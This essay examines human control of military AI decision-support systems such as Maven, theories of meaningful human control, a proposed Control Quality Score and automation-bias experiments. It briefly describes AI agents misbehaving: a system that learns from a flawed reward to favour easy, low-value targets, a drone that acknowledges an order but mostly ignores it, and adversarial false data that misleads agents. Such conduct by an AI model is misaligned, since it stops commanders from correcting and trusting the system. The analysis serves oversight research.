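# Human control of military AI decision systems, and who should check them

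## What do military decision-support systems do, and what is there to check?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and interprets data and offers assessments, targets or courses of action to commanders or their staff. It does not fire weapons, and a person reads its proposals and decides what to do, so policymakers have paid it less attention than they have to autonomous weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that having a person decide is false reassurance, because the software has already shaped the choice by the time the person makes it.

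Armed forces now use decision-support systems in war on a large scale. The best known is the Maven Smart System. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of fighting against Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). US officials insist that people made the final decisions. Whether those decisions amounted to control depends on whether anyone involved could have recognised a wrong recommendation. Working out who could have done so requires knowing what the software does and where people are still involved.

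### From sensor to strike

Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* has described the usual steps in military targeting, in an account relayed by Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff issue the orders that send aircraft. Handing work from one group to the next takes time, but it also means that people with different training consider the same target.

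An imagined case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows how software changes this. Analysts ask a system for targets in their area. It fuses conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and posts by civilians who have noticed military movement, working out which of them concern the same thing in the same place. It then returns a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. Then word comes that the vehicles are about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time only for aircraft already overhead. The munition they carry has a larger blast, so the estimate of civilian harm goes up, and the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that harm against letting the target go.

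*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of Maven, a US military decision-support system. In 2024 the Maven deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video, and an analyst reviews the label. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The same user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

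| Link in the chain | Who or what may now do the work | An error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors and databases; in newer systems, software that picks its own sources | A missing, outdated or falsified source |
| Fusion | Software | An old record attached to a new image |
| Assessment | Software, with an analyst to confirm it | A civilian vehicle with a military label |
| Ranking of targets and options | Software | A better option left off the list, or too low an estimate of civilian harm |
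| Approval | A commander, with legal and policy advisers | Assent without a separate look |
| Action and damage assessment | Military crews; software helps to read the results | Harm that the same sensors do not show |

Decision-support software can greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In principle, the software also gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time fetching data and 3 percent analysing it.

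Commanders can also spend that time on more targets. US forces struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours against Iran, which averages about 86 seconds for each decision, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of strategy. The average doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a target, because staffs work in parallel and may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But it suggests how little time the approving officers had to go back to the sources.

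### Three meanings of "evaluation"

People who discuss these systems use "evaluation" to mean quite different things, and they can argue for a long time about whether somebody has "evaluated" a recommendation before they notice they are using the word differently.

In the example of the concealed vehicles, the system's *assessment of the situation* is a claim about the world, namely that the vehicles are missile launchers at a particular location, with 90 percent confidence. A *machine evaluator's score* is a second AI component's claim about an output. The evaluator might rate how well the assessment fits the sources, rank three strike options, or flag an option that breaks a rule the commander has set. An *assessor's judgement* is a person's or organisation's conclusion about whether the software, machine evaluator and trained users are together fit for a stated use, such as finding launchers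 in open desert by day.

A good result in one sense does not guarantee a good result in another. A false assessment can score highly if the machine evaluator uses the same bad data. A system that an assessor has correctly judged fit for use will still be wrong about some individual trucks.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which produces data about behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges those data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system is a third step. It usually belongs to an official outside the test organisation, the fielding authority, who weighs the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. The paper also distinguishes between assessing the model alone, an agent (the model with its memory, its tools and the program that keeps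 it running from step to step), and the deployed system, with several agents and the people who work with them. Evidence about a model does not necessarily hold for the headquarters that uses it.

### Before, during and after

*Before fielding*, testers can run many cases to which they know the answer, with nobody under fire, but they have to guess the conditions of use. *At the decision*, staff have the real case in front of them, but they have the least time to examine it and cannot look up the right answer. *Afterwards*, investigators may have wreckage and witnesses. Their findings come too late to help the people at that target, but might help those at the next.

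Checking a strike afterwards requires records. The War on the Rocks essay describes how the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Reviewers cannot do the same when software nominates a target through steps no one can trace. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, written at the US National Defense University, also worry that if staff judge a strike's effects through the data systems that recommended it, they infer the outcome when they should observe it, and an error in the recommendation then appears to be confirmed.

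Testing is also harder to separate from use with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. An agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined a week earlier, even if no engineer has changed it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field such a system becomes "a continuing act".

### Command, control and the loop

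Command and control are different tasks, though military writers pair the words so often that the difference gets lost. Command means setting aims and limits, including what the force should achieve, what it may not hit, how much risk to civilians is tolerable, and who may give approval. As events unfold, commanders exercise control by redirecting, pausing or calling off the operation. In the imagined case, the instruction to look for targets in that area is part of command, and the second request, made after a report that the vehicles are about to move, is part of control.

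Either can fail while the other appears to work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that has learned, from a slightly wrong reward in training, to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones. Its commander can stop any single strike and still not get the campaign he asked for. Conversely, a commander may set sound limits but not learn that the target has changed until the munition has left the aircraft.

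Decisions also differ in level. A tactical decision concerns a particular engagement, while a strategic decision concerns the purpose of the war and whether to widen or end it. One strike can be both, as in the War on the Rocks essay's hypothetical case of an enemy commander who could lawfully be killed but is also in secret ceasefire talks. According to the essay, in British practice the legal adviser answers whether the force could strike, and the policy adviser answers whether it should. An analyst can use another photograph to settle whether a truck is a launcher, but not to settle whether the force should strike.

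Writers on autonomy classify systems by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when the system must wait for approval before it acts, *on the loop* when it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when it acts and nobody can intervene. These labels don't describe what the person knows. The human's role can also change from task to task. The head of US Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all the work of its AI agents "right now", while his staff decided what to let the agents do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

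### Maven: in use

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone video. Google worked on it but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over. The Maven Smart System platform grew out of the project. Official descriptions of what it does vary. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it on its website as a tool that fuses sensor data "for real-time object detection". Stanley, who heads the office, told an audience in March 2026 that users now go from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target", all in one system. An assessor who tested only object detection would miss most of what he described.

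Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Harper reports. Every Marine Corps command could have access from 1 October, according to Terrill in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a permanent line in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators at the time. The official in charge of the training plan said that units were getting the system "so fast" that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible.

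Sources disagree about what large language models contribute. Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's model Claude until a dispute over terms of use led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it; CSIS could not say what would replace it. According to Defense One, Claude did not itself recommend targets but served as an interface that helped the other modules work together. The War on the Rocks essay describes Maven, "running Anthropic's Claude", as helping to generate and prioritise targets. A former technology chief for Maven at the government's mapping agency gave an account somewhere between these two, telling the writer of a book on the project that such models help analysts to read an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. The accounts may be compatible. An interface that summarises thousands of detections has to leave most of them out, which affects which targets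 people discuss, whichever module produced the list.

In these statements, officials readily discuss users, targets and speed, but they give no error rate for the war and no figure for how often an analyst or commander rejected a recommendation. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because a rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that the staff are inattentive.

### Agent Network: announced

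The newer project, Agent Network, is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the US military AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary) signed on 9 January 2026. The project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

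The public launch followed on 25 June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". Partners include Palantir, the smaller firm Lumbra and three regional US commands. The Department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, with humans in "supervisory roles". Together, these accounts suggest that a person will approve strikes but may only supervise the searching and drafting that come before them.

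The announcement contains no fielding date or test results. The Department did not explain how the agents will choose their sources and rank options, or whether a machine evaluator will check them. An intelligence-security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge across the Department (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

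The promise of testing is also in tension with the strategy behind it. The Secretary wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and gives a board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. He calls for the removal of "blockers" in a list that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the things that slow the work down, though a generous reader could take the sentence to mean obstacles *to* testing. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its users intend. He names speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and mission impact as measures of progress, so accuracy would count only as part of mission impact.

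### Where disagreement would come from

Suppose the commander in the imagined case has doubts. The screen shows vehicles, a confidence of 90 percent, three ranked options and a modest estimate of civilian harm. To object, the commander needs a reason, which could come from an analyst who has looked at the raw image, a source the software did not use, or a no-strike list that somebody else maintains. If the system chose the facts, scored the options and proposed the action, the confidence level, the ranking and any explanation it gives on request all depend on the same selection of data. A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, after a fault in this kind of underlying data. A record still treated the building as part of a military base.

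A shared screen need not have this effect. CSIS argues that Maven lets analysts move quickly from a label to the imagery beneath it, and an analyst with the time and training to read that imagery has an independent basis for judging the label. The War on the Rocks essay proposes adding an adversarial AI to the targeting process to keep testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This might help a great deal if the second AI has access to information the first system lacked. If it doesn't, and no analyst has checked the sources, the commander can only accept the recommendation on trust or reject it on a hunch.

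## What must a commander know and be able to do for control to be real?

A commander who can only trust a recommendation or reject it on a hunch lacks what diplomats and campaigners call "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons, coined the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons (Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that governments took an interest partly because officials could understand the idea without technical knowledge. But the phrase did not specify what a person would have to know or do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to answer that question with a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and even their critics tend to start from it.

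### Tracking and tracing

Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on helps to cause a strike but has no meaningful control over it. The same is true of an officer who has no idea what the software can do. To explain what is missing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers of moral responsibility, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is properly their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees that he ought to go outside and help a stranger, but cannot bring himself to do it, fails the first requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count software as part of a commander's decision process, so they apply both requirements to the commander and the software together. This gives them two necessary conditions for control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

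A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target, and the system reports that there are none. Even if the report is true, the system meets the condition only if it would have reported children had they been there, and the plan would then have changed. A well-known image classifier gave correct answers without responding to the relevant facts. It told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

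These reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the commander's, and they need not be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has control of the weapon, which is why she is guilty.

Tracing requires that at least one person among those who design or use the system can understand both what it is able to do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which everyone acts in good faith but nobody meets this condition. The programmers know the software's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the software because they have had too little training.

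Users also have a duty to check, before any particular decision arises, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system leaves him able to avoid a collision. He can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers and inspectors, and the designers owe him a system that he can question without undue difficulty. The US Army was developing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, which leaves little time for such questions.

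Wood objects that tracking requires too much. He controls the thermostat in his office, although it cannot detect that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. If the colleague falls ill, Wood has been careless, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. This is a good objection to requiring the machine itself to weigh moral reasons. It is weaker against a condition that covers the machine and its operators together, and weaker still for decision-support systems, because they advise their users on what to do and a thermostat does not.

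### Official wording, and the life of a system

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, instead calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer can form a sound view of a plan and be unable to change it. The directive does not define "appropriate", but Wood quotes some more concrete requirements from it. Trained operators must find the system readily understandable, get clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Even if a system meets these requirements, its operator might still not know whether a building on the screen is a barracks.

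The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, released in January 2026, classifies control by when people exercise it (beforehand or in real time), by whom (one person or several), and by whether they act on the system directly or indirectly. It lists 17 methods, including design guidelines, measures of how well people understand their situation, and training for whole organisations. The group found no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group holds that control belongs to a "socio-technical system" of people, machines and institutions, and needs attention for as long as the AI is in service. If that is right, no supplier can deliver human control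 as a software feature. But when control depends on so many people over many years, it is hard to determine who is responsible for losing it.

The AutoPractices project at the University of Southern Denmark gives a more usable definition. It prefers the term "human agency", which its *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) defines as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in the relevant context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. The project divides a system's life into nine stages, from before development to review and retirement, and argues that people can strengthen or weaken this capacity at each of them. An engineer who decides that the screen will show three options, or a procurement officer who signs a contract that doesn't provide access to the logs, partly determines what a commander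 will know years later.

Bode (2026), who led the project, wrote in notes for June talks on military AI in Geneva that neglecting those stages leads to *nominal* control, in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Her remedies include letting users cross-check the software's output against other sources of intelligence, giving them a channel to the people who built and tested it, and keeping records that carry concerns up and down the chain of command. The project drew its recommendations from 49 practitioners and scholars, so they are informed opinion about what helps rather than measurements of how much it helps.

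### Can people exercise control in advance?

If engineers and planners decide so much in advance, perhaps no person is needed at the moment of action. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes *prior* control as making the moral decisions before a problem arises, in contrast to *real-time* control. Soldiers have always relied on some prior control, as with anti-tank mines, which nobody supervises when a vehicle drives over them.

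Wood argues from the example of a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Commanders who know this can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are in bed, set it to shut down after an hour, and require a camera match before it fires. Each limit rules out some possible errors, bringing the weapon's behaviour closer to what the commander wanted. On this view, people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but can stay out of the "firing loop", where the machine applies them. Wood adds that Human Rights Watch's demand for human control over every individual attack would rule out missile-defence systems that armed forces already use. He assumes that users act in good faith and know their equipment, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

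Wood is much more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons, even though a person using decision support still makes every decision. He argues that a weapon extends its user's will when it carries out a plan the user has thought through, whereas software that recommends decisions encourages people to offload their will onto it. Someone planning an autonomous attack has to consider bystanders and failures in advance, because there will be no later opportunity. A commander using a decision-support system gets involved after the software has framed the question, and automation bias then inclines the commander to accept its recommendation. Wood acknowledges that design and training can prevent this.

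His distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the difference between weapons and advice. A planner who accepts the target area and the hour of attack from a decision-support system has handed over the judgement that was supposed to make the weapon an extension of his will. A commander keeps much of her judgement if she writes down what would make a plan unacceptable before opening the system's list of recommendations.

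Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, arguing that late human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because time is short and people are tired and frightened. In his example, soldiers see a white van after receiving a report that links one to a threat. They can judge the van by its movements and timing, but if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a soldier under pressure to do better. He also argues that the armed forces should decide beforehand, as a matter of policy, how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians. Santoro would keep people at the front to monitor for signs that the whole system is going wrong, and he thinks this fits Directive 3000.09,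 which doesn't specify where human judgement must come in.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answered an earlier version of the argument, which held that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that people need not be close to the action to control it, but argue that a procedure can require a general to assess an autonomous weapon without making the general able to do so. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what the general would have to consider. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, the risk that the enemy will tamper with its software, the training of its operators, and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

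Santoro's example also has problems. He limits his objection to relying on an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and he is probably right about that operator. But commanders often have more information, such as a radio call from a patrol that has just spoken to the van's driver. His monitors would also need more, since they can hardly notice that the system has begun to misjudge vans unless somebody finds out what was in some of them. And a faulty model will make the same mistake about every van, whereas two tired soldiers may make different ones.

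Limits set in advance work well when they depend on facts that change slowly and that somebody has checked. Wood's tank hunter might be safe in an empty desert for an hour. But a rule against striking schools won't protect a school that the database lists as part of a military base. In that case, someone needs both a reason to doubt the database and the power to stop the strike.

### The Control Quality Score

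*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring how much control humans have over a system from minute to minute, instead of asking whether it is under human control. The paper is about AI agents that interpret orders, make their own plans and may work in groups. Its Control Quality Score combines six inputs, each on a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Input | How to calculate it | Alert below |
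|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Average match between what operators meant by a set of instructions and what the agent took them to mean | 0.7 |
| Correction | Change in behaviour after a correction, divided by the change the operator intended; then divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Agreement | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the largest gap allowed | 0.6 |
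| Reversibility | Share of an "irreversibility budget" still unspent; each action costs between 0 and 1 | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed a summary of the agent's state, as a share of the longest time allowed | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | Share of agents that respond correctly to a small test command and keep to their orders | 0.7 |

The score is simply the lowest of the six:

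**Control Quality Score = min (interpretation, correction, agreement, reversibility, freshness, group coherence)**

An average would hide a serious failure. If five inputs score 1.0 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.85, which looks high, but the minimum is 0.1.

Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the operators check the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they can do little more than protect themselves and hold position, and they need explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2 they fall back on a safe behaviour that people chose in advance, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so an agent cannot reason its way around them.

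Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. In minute 23 an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them become confident that there is an important target nearby. The commander does not share that confidence, so agreement drops and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. In minute 28 the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, the drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions, and the commander resets that drone's beliefs. A person was "in the loop" throughout, but unlike that label, the score reflects when an agent accepts an order and largely carries on as before.

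However, the numbers need more work. In the scenario, the target for the correction input is 1.0 at the start and after the reset, but 0.6 in minute 28. If it had stayed at 1.0, the score in minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which the drones need permission for everything. The paper also acknowledges that an enemy could feed in false data to lower the score and paralyse the drones.

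The agreement input has a more basic flaw. It compares the operator's confidence with the agent's, so an operator who copies the figure on the screen gets a perfect result. Automation bias would raise the score. Freshness has a similar weakness, because an operator can confirm a summary without reading it.

Somebody would therefore have to validate the score before anyone relied on it. Sahoo proposes that developers build the instruments, procurement agencies verify that the measurements are accurate, and national regulators set standards and audit compliance. The agent keeps the running total of its own irreversible actions, so part of the evidence would come from the system under examination. Sahoo says that the six measures still need calibration, and the paper reports no trial in which a falling score warned of a real loss of control. To run such a trial, researchers would have to plant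 errors and check whether the score fell when people missed them.

### Six conditions that an observer can check

These accounts differ, but they share many requirements. The table restates those requirements as conditions that someone could look for in a headquarters without settling what "meaningful" means.

| Condition | What the commander needs | What an observer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The source and date of the facts on which a plan depends, and some source outside the system | Whether the commander can name the fact that would change the decision, and where it came from |
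| Understanding | A working knowledge of what the system does badly and what its scores measure | Whether the staff expect trouble when a case falls outside the system's limits |
| Time | Long enough for at least one useful check | How long the check takes, compared with the gap between recommendation and approval |
| Authority | The right to refuse, delay or amend | Orders, past refusals, and what happened to those who refused |
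| A real alternative | Something else to do, including nothing | Whether the staff can still write a plan without the software |
| Traceability | A named person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for its use | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision from the records |

With prior control, some of these conditions apply to the person who set the limits, months earlier and perhaps in another country. Sahoo's rule of the minimum seems right even without the numbers, because an extra hour doesn't help a commander who has nothing to check the plan against.

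### Three plans for a bridge

In a hypothetical case, it is 03:20 and a brigade commander has orders to close an enemy supply route by 06:00. Trucks use the route every night, crossing a bridge beside a village. A decision agent has written three plans, and a machine evaluator has scored them. An air strike on the bridge gets 91, artillery fire on the road through the village gets 84, and a ground raid to blow up the bridge gets 62. All three show almost no expected harm to civilians. The aircraft need her approval by 03:40.

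All three plans assume that the village is empty. The *information* behind that assumption is a nine-day-old evacuation report, and the commander has to open two more screens to see its date. Her civil-affairs officer heard yesterday that families were going back, but nobody entered this in the system. If he is in the room and she asks him, she has information that the software lacks, and Santoro's objection to late overrides no longer applies.

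Her *understanding* matters as much. The evaluator estimates civilian harm from the same evacuation report, so all three reassuring estimates depend on that report. She may wrongly suppose that the evaluator has checked the village independently.

A drone could look at the village in 35 minutes, and she has the *time* to wait for it if she thinks to ask where the 03:40 deadline came from. That deadline is 20 minutes away, but it applies only to the air strike, and the guns could fire at 05:00. Her *authority* to wait is less certain. She may reject any of the plans, but only division can extend the 06:00 deadline, and she has no authority to wait if nobody there answers the telephone.

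The three plans offer little real choice, because all of them endanger the village if the belief that it is empty is wrong. The air strike and the artillery are equally dangerous in that case, and even the raid sends soldiers with explosives towards houses they believe to be empty. A *real alternative* would be to block the road several kilometres away, or to let the trucks through for one more night. Somebody has to work out what either would involve, and a brigade that has cut its planning staff because the software is so quick may have nobody to do it.

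Prior control might have served her better than vigilance at 03:20. If division had ruled months earlier that any plan near houses needs a report on their occupants less than a day old, the software could have held back all three plans and requested the drone. But someone would have had to foresee that villagers would come home. The Control Quality Score would probably not have helped, because the agent has understood its orders, she has made no corrections that it could resist, and if she believes what is on the screen, she and the agent agree completely.

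Suppose she does send the drone, and it shows lights in half the houses. The air strike and the artillery would now endanger the villagers, while a raid with a warning to the residents would endanger thirty of her soldiers. She could know every relevant fact and still not find that the reasons favour one plan. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that cases like this are a problem for both tracking and tracing. A system cannot follow her reasons to a decision if they don't favour one. The evaluator will still rank the plans, because its formula gives relative weights to soldiers and villagers. An investigator can trace the decision to her if she orders the raid and records why, but if she takes the plan with the highest score, the choice traces back to whoever set the weights, quite possibly an engineer who never thought of them as a choice between soldiers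 and villagers.

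## How often do people catch a wrong machine recommendation?

The commander at the bridge can catch the mistake only because one of her officers heard that families were going home, and only if she asks him. Armed forces don't publish how often commanders catch such mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from experiments, often with cadets or members of the public. The results are more mixed than the usual warnings about "rubber-stamping" suggest. Cadets usually resist a wrong recommendation when the evidence against it is in front of them. Researchers know much less about how a tired officer responds at the end of a night shift, when finding that evidence means searching through other screens.

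### The older findings

In an experiment on automation bias published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without one. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not announce, and errors of commission, following the aid even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

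A related problem is the loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching a machine do it. Software meant to free analysts to think may therefore help less than hoped, because analysts who had to fetch their own data probably learned something about it in the process.

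More reliable software can make people worse at catching its errors. Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Armed forces have trusted machines both too much and too little. Two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of leaving the batteries on automatic settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and her co-authors describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat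 system.

Psychologists call the second tendency "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes would choose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm was better. Later experiments suggest that obvious mistakes put people off more than equally wrong ones that are hard to spot, although commanders need to be most suspicious of the subtle ones.

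### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which they saw an aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds with its features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

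People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. However, few participants were experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

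Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who first takes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and then accepts a correct recommendation is using the machine as intended. The participants also had little reason to trust their own answers over someone else's, because in practice they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, and tossing a coin would have got 2.5.

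Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1). The comparison group did so in 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores.

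This result is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think military education may partly explain it, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right during practice compared with the public's 52 percent. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for differences this large.

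The 8.3 percent figure understates how many of the AI's errors got through, because it leaves out cadets who had already given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those cases matter too, since a misidentified aircraft is in the same danger whether an officer copied the machine's mistake or made it alone. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, 23 percent were wrong before any advice arrived. Adding the 8 percent who switched, roughly 31 percent of the AI's errors would have survived. This is only a rough illustration, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

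Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups. That figure may overstate how often people rejected correct advice, because the counts seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to reject.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel provide stronger evidence of distrust. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran the experiments for *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral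 damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study, but he is right that many legal and ethical writers have treated automation bias in targeting as a fact without testing it.

However, a soldier who trusts the software less may reject more good strikes and more bad strikes in equal proportion, without being any better at telling them apart. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that no enemy would escape if they rejected a strike.

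Australian researchers came closer to measuring the quality of decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each. The cadets played a gunner covering a patrol by remote control, and had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition system, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

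A sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect, and the researchers had told the cadets that labels might be wrong. Still, the cadets needed help in one of the two settings, where they made far more mistakes when the stranger had a camera than when he had a rifle. Correct labels did not detectably reduce those mistakes. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. A commander reading an assessment fused from intercepted calls and a nine-day-old report can't look for themselves the way a gunner with a clear picture can.

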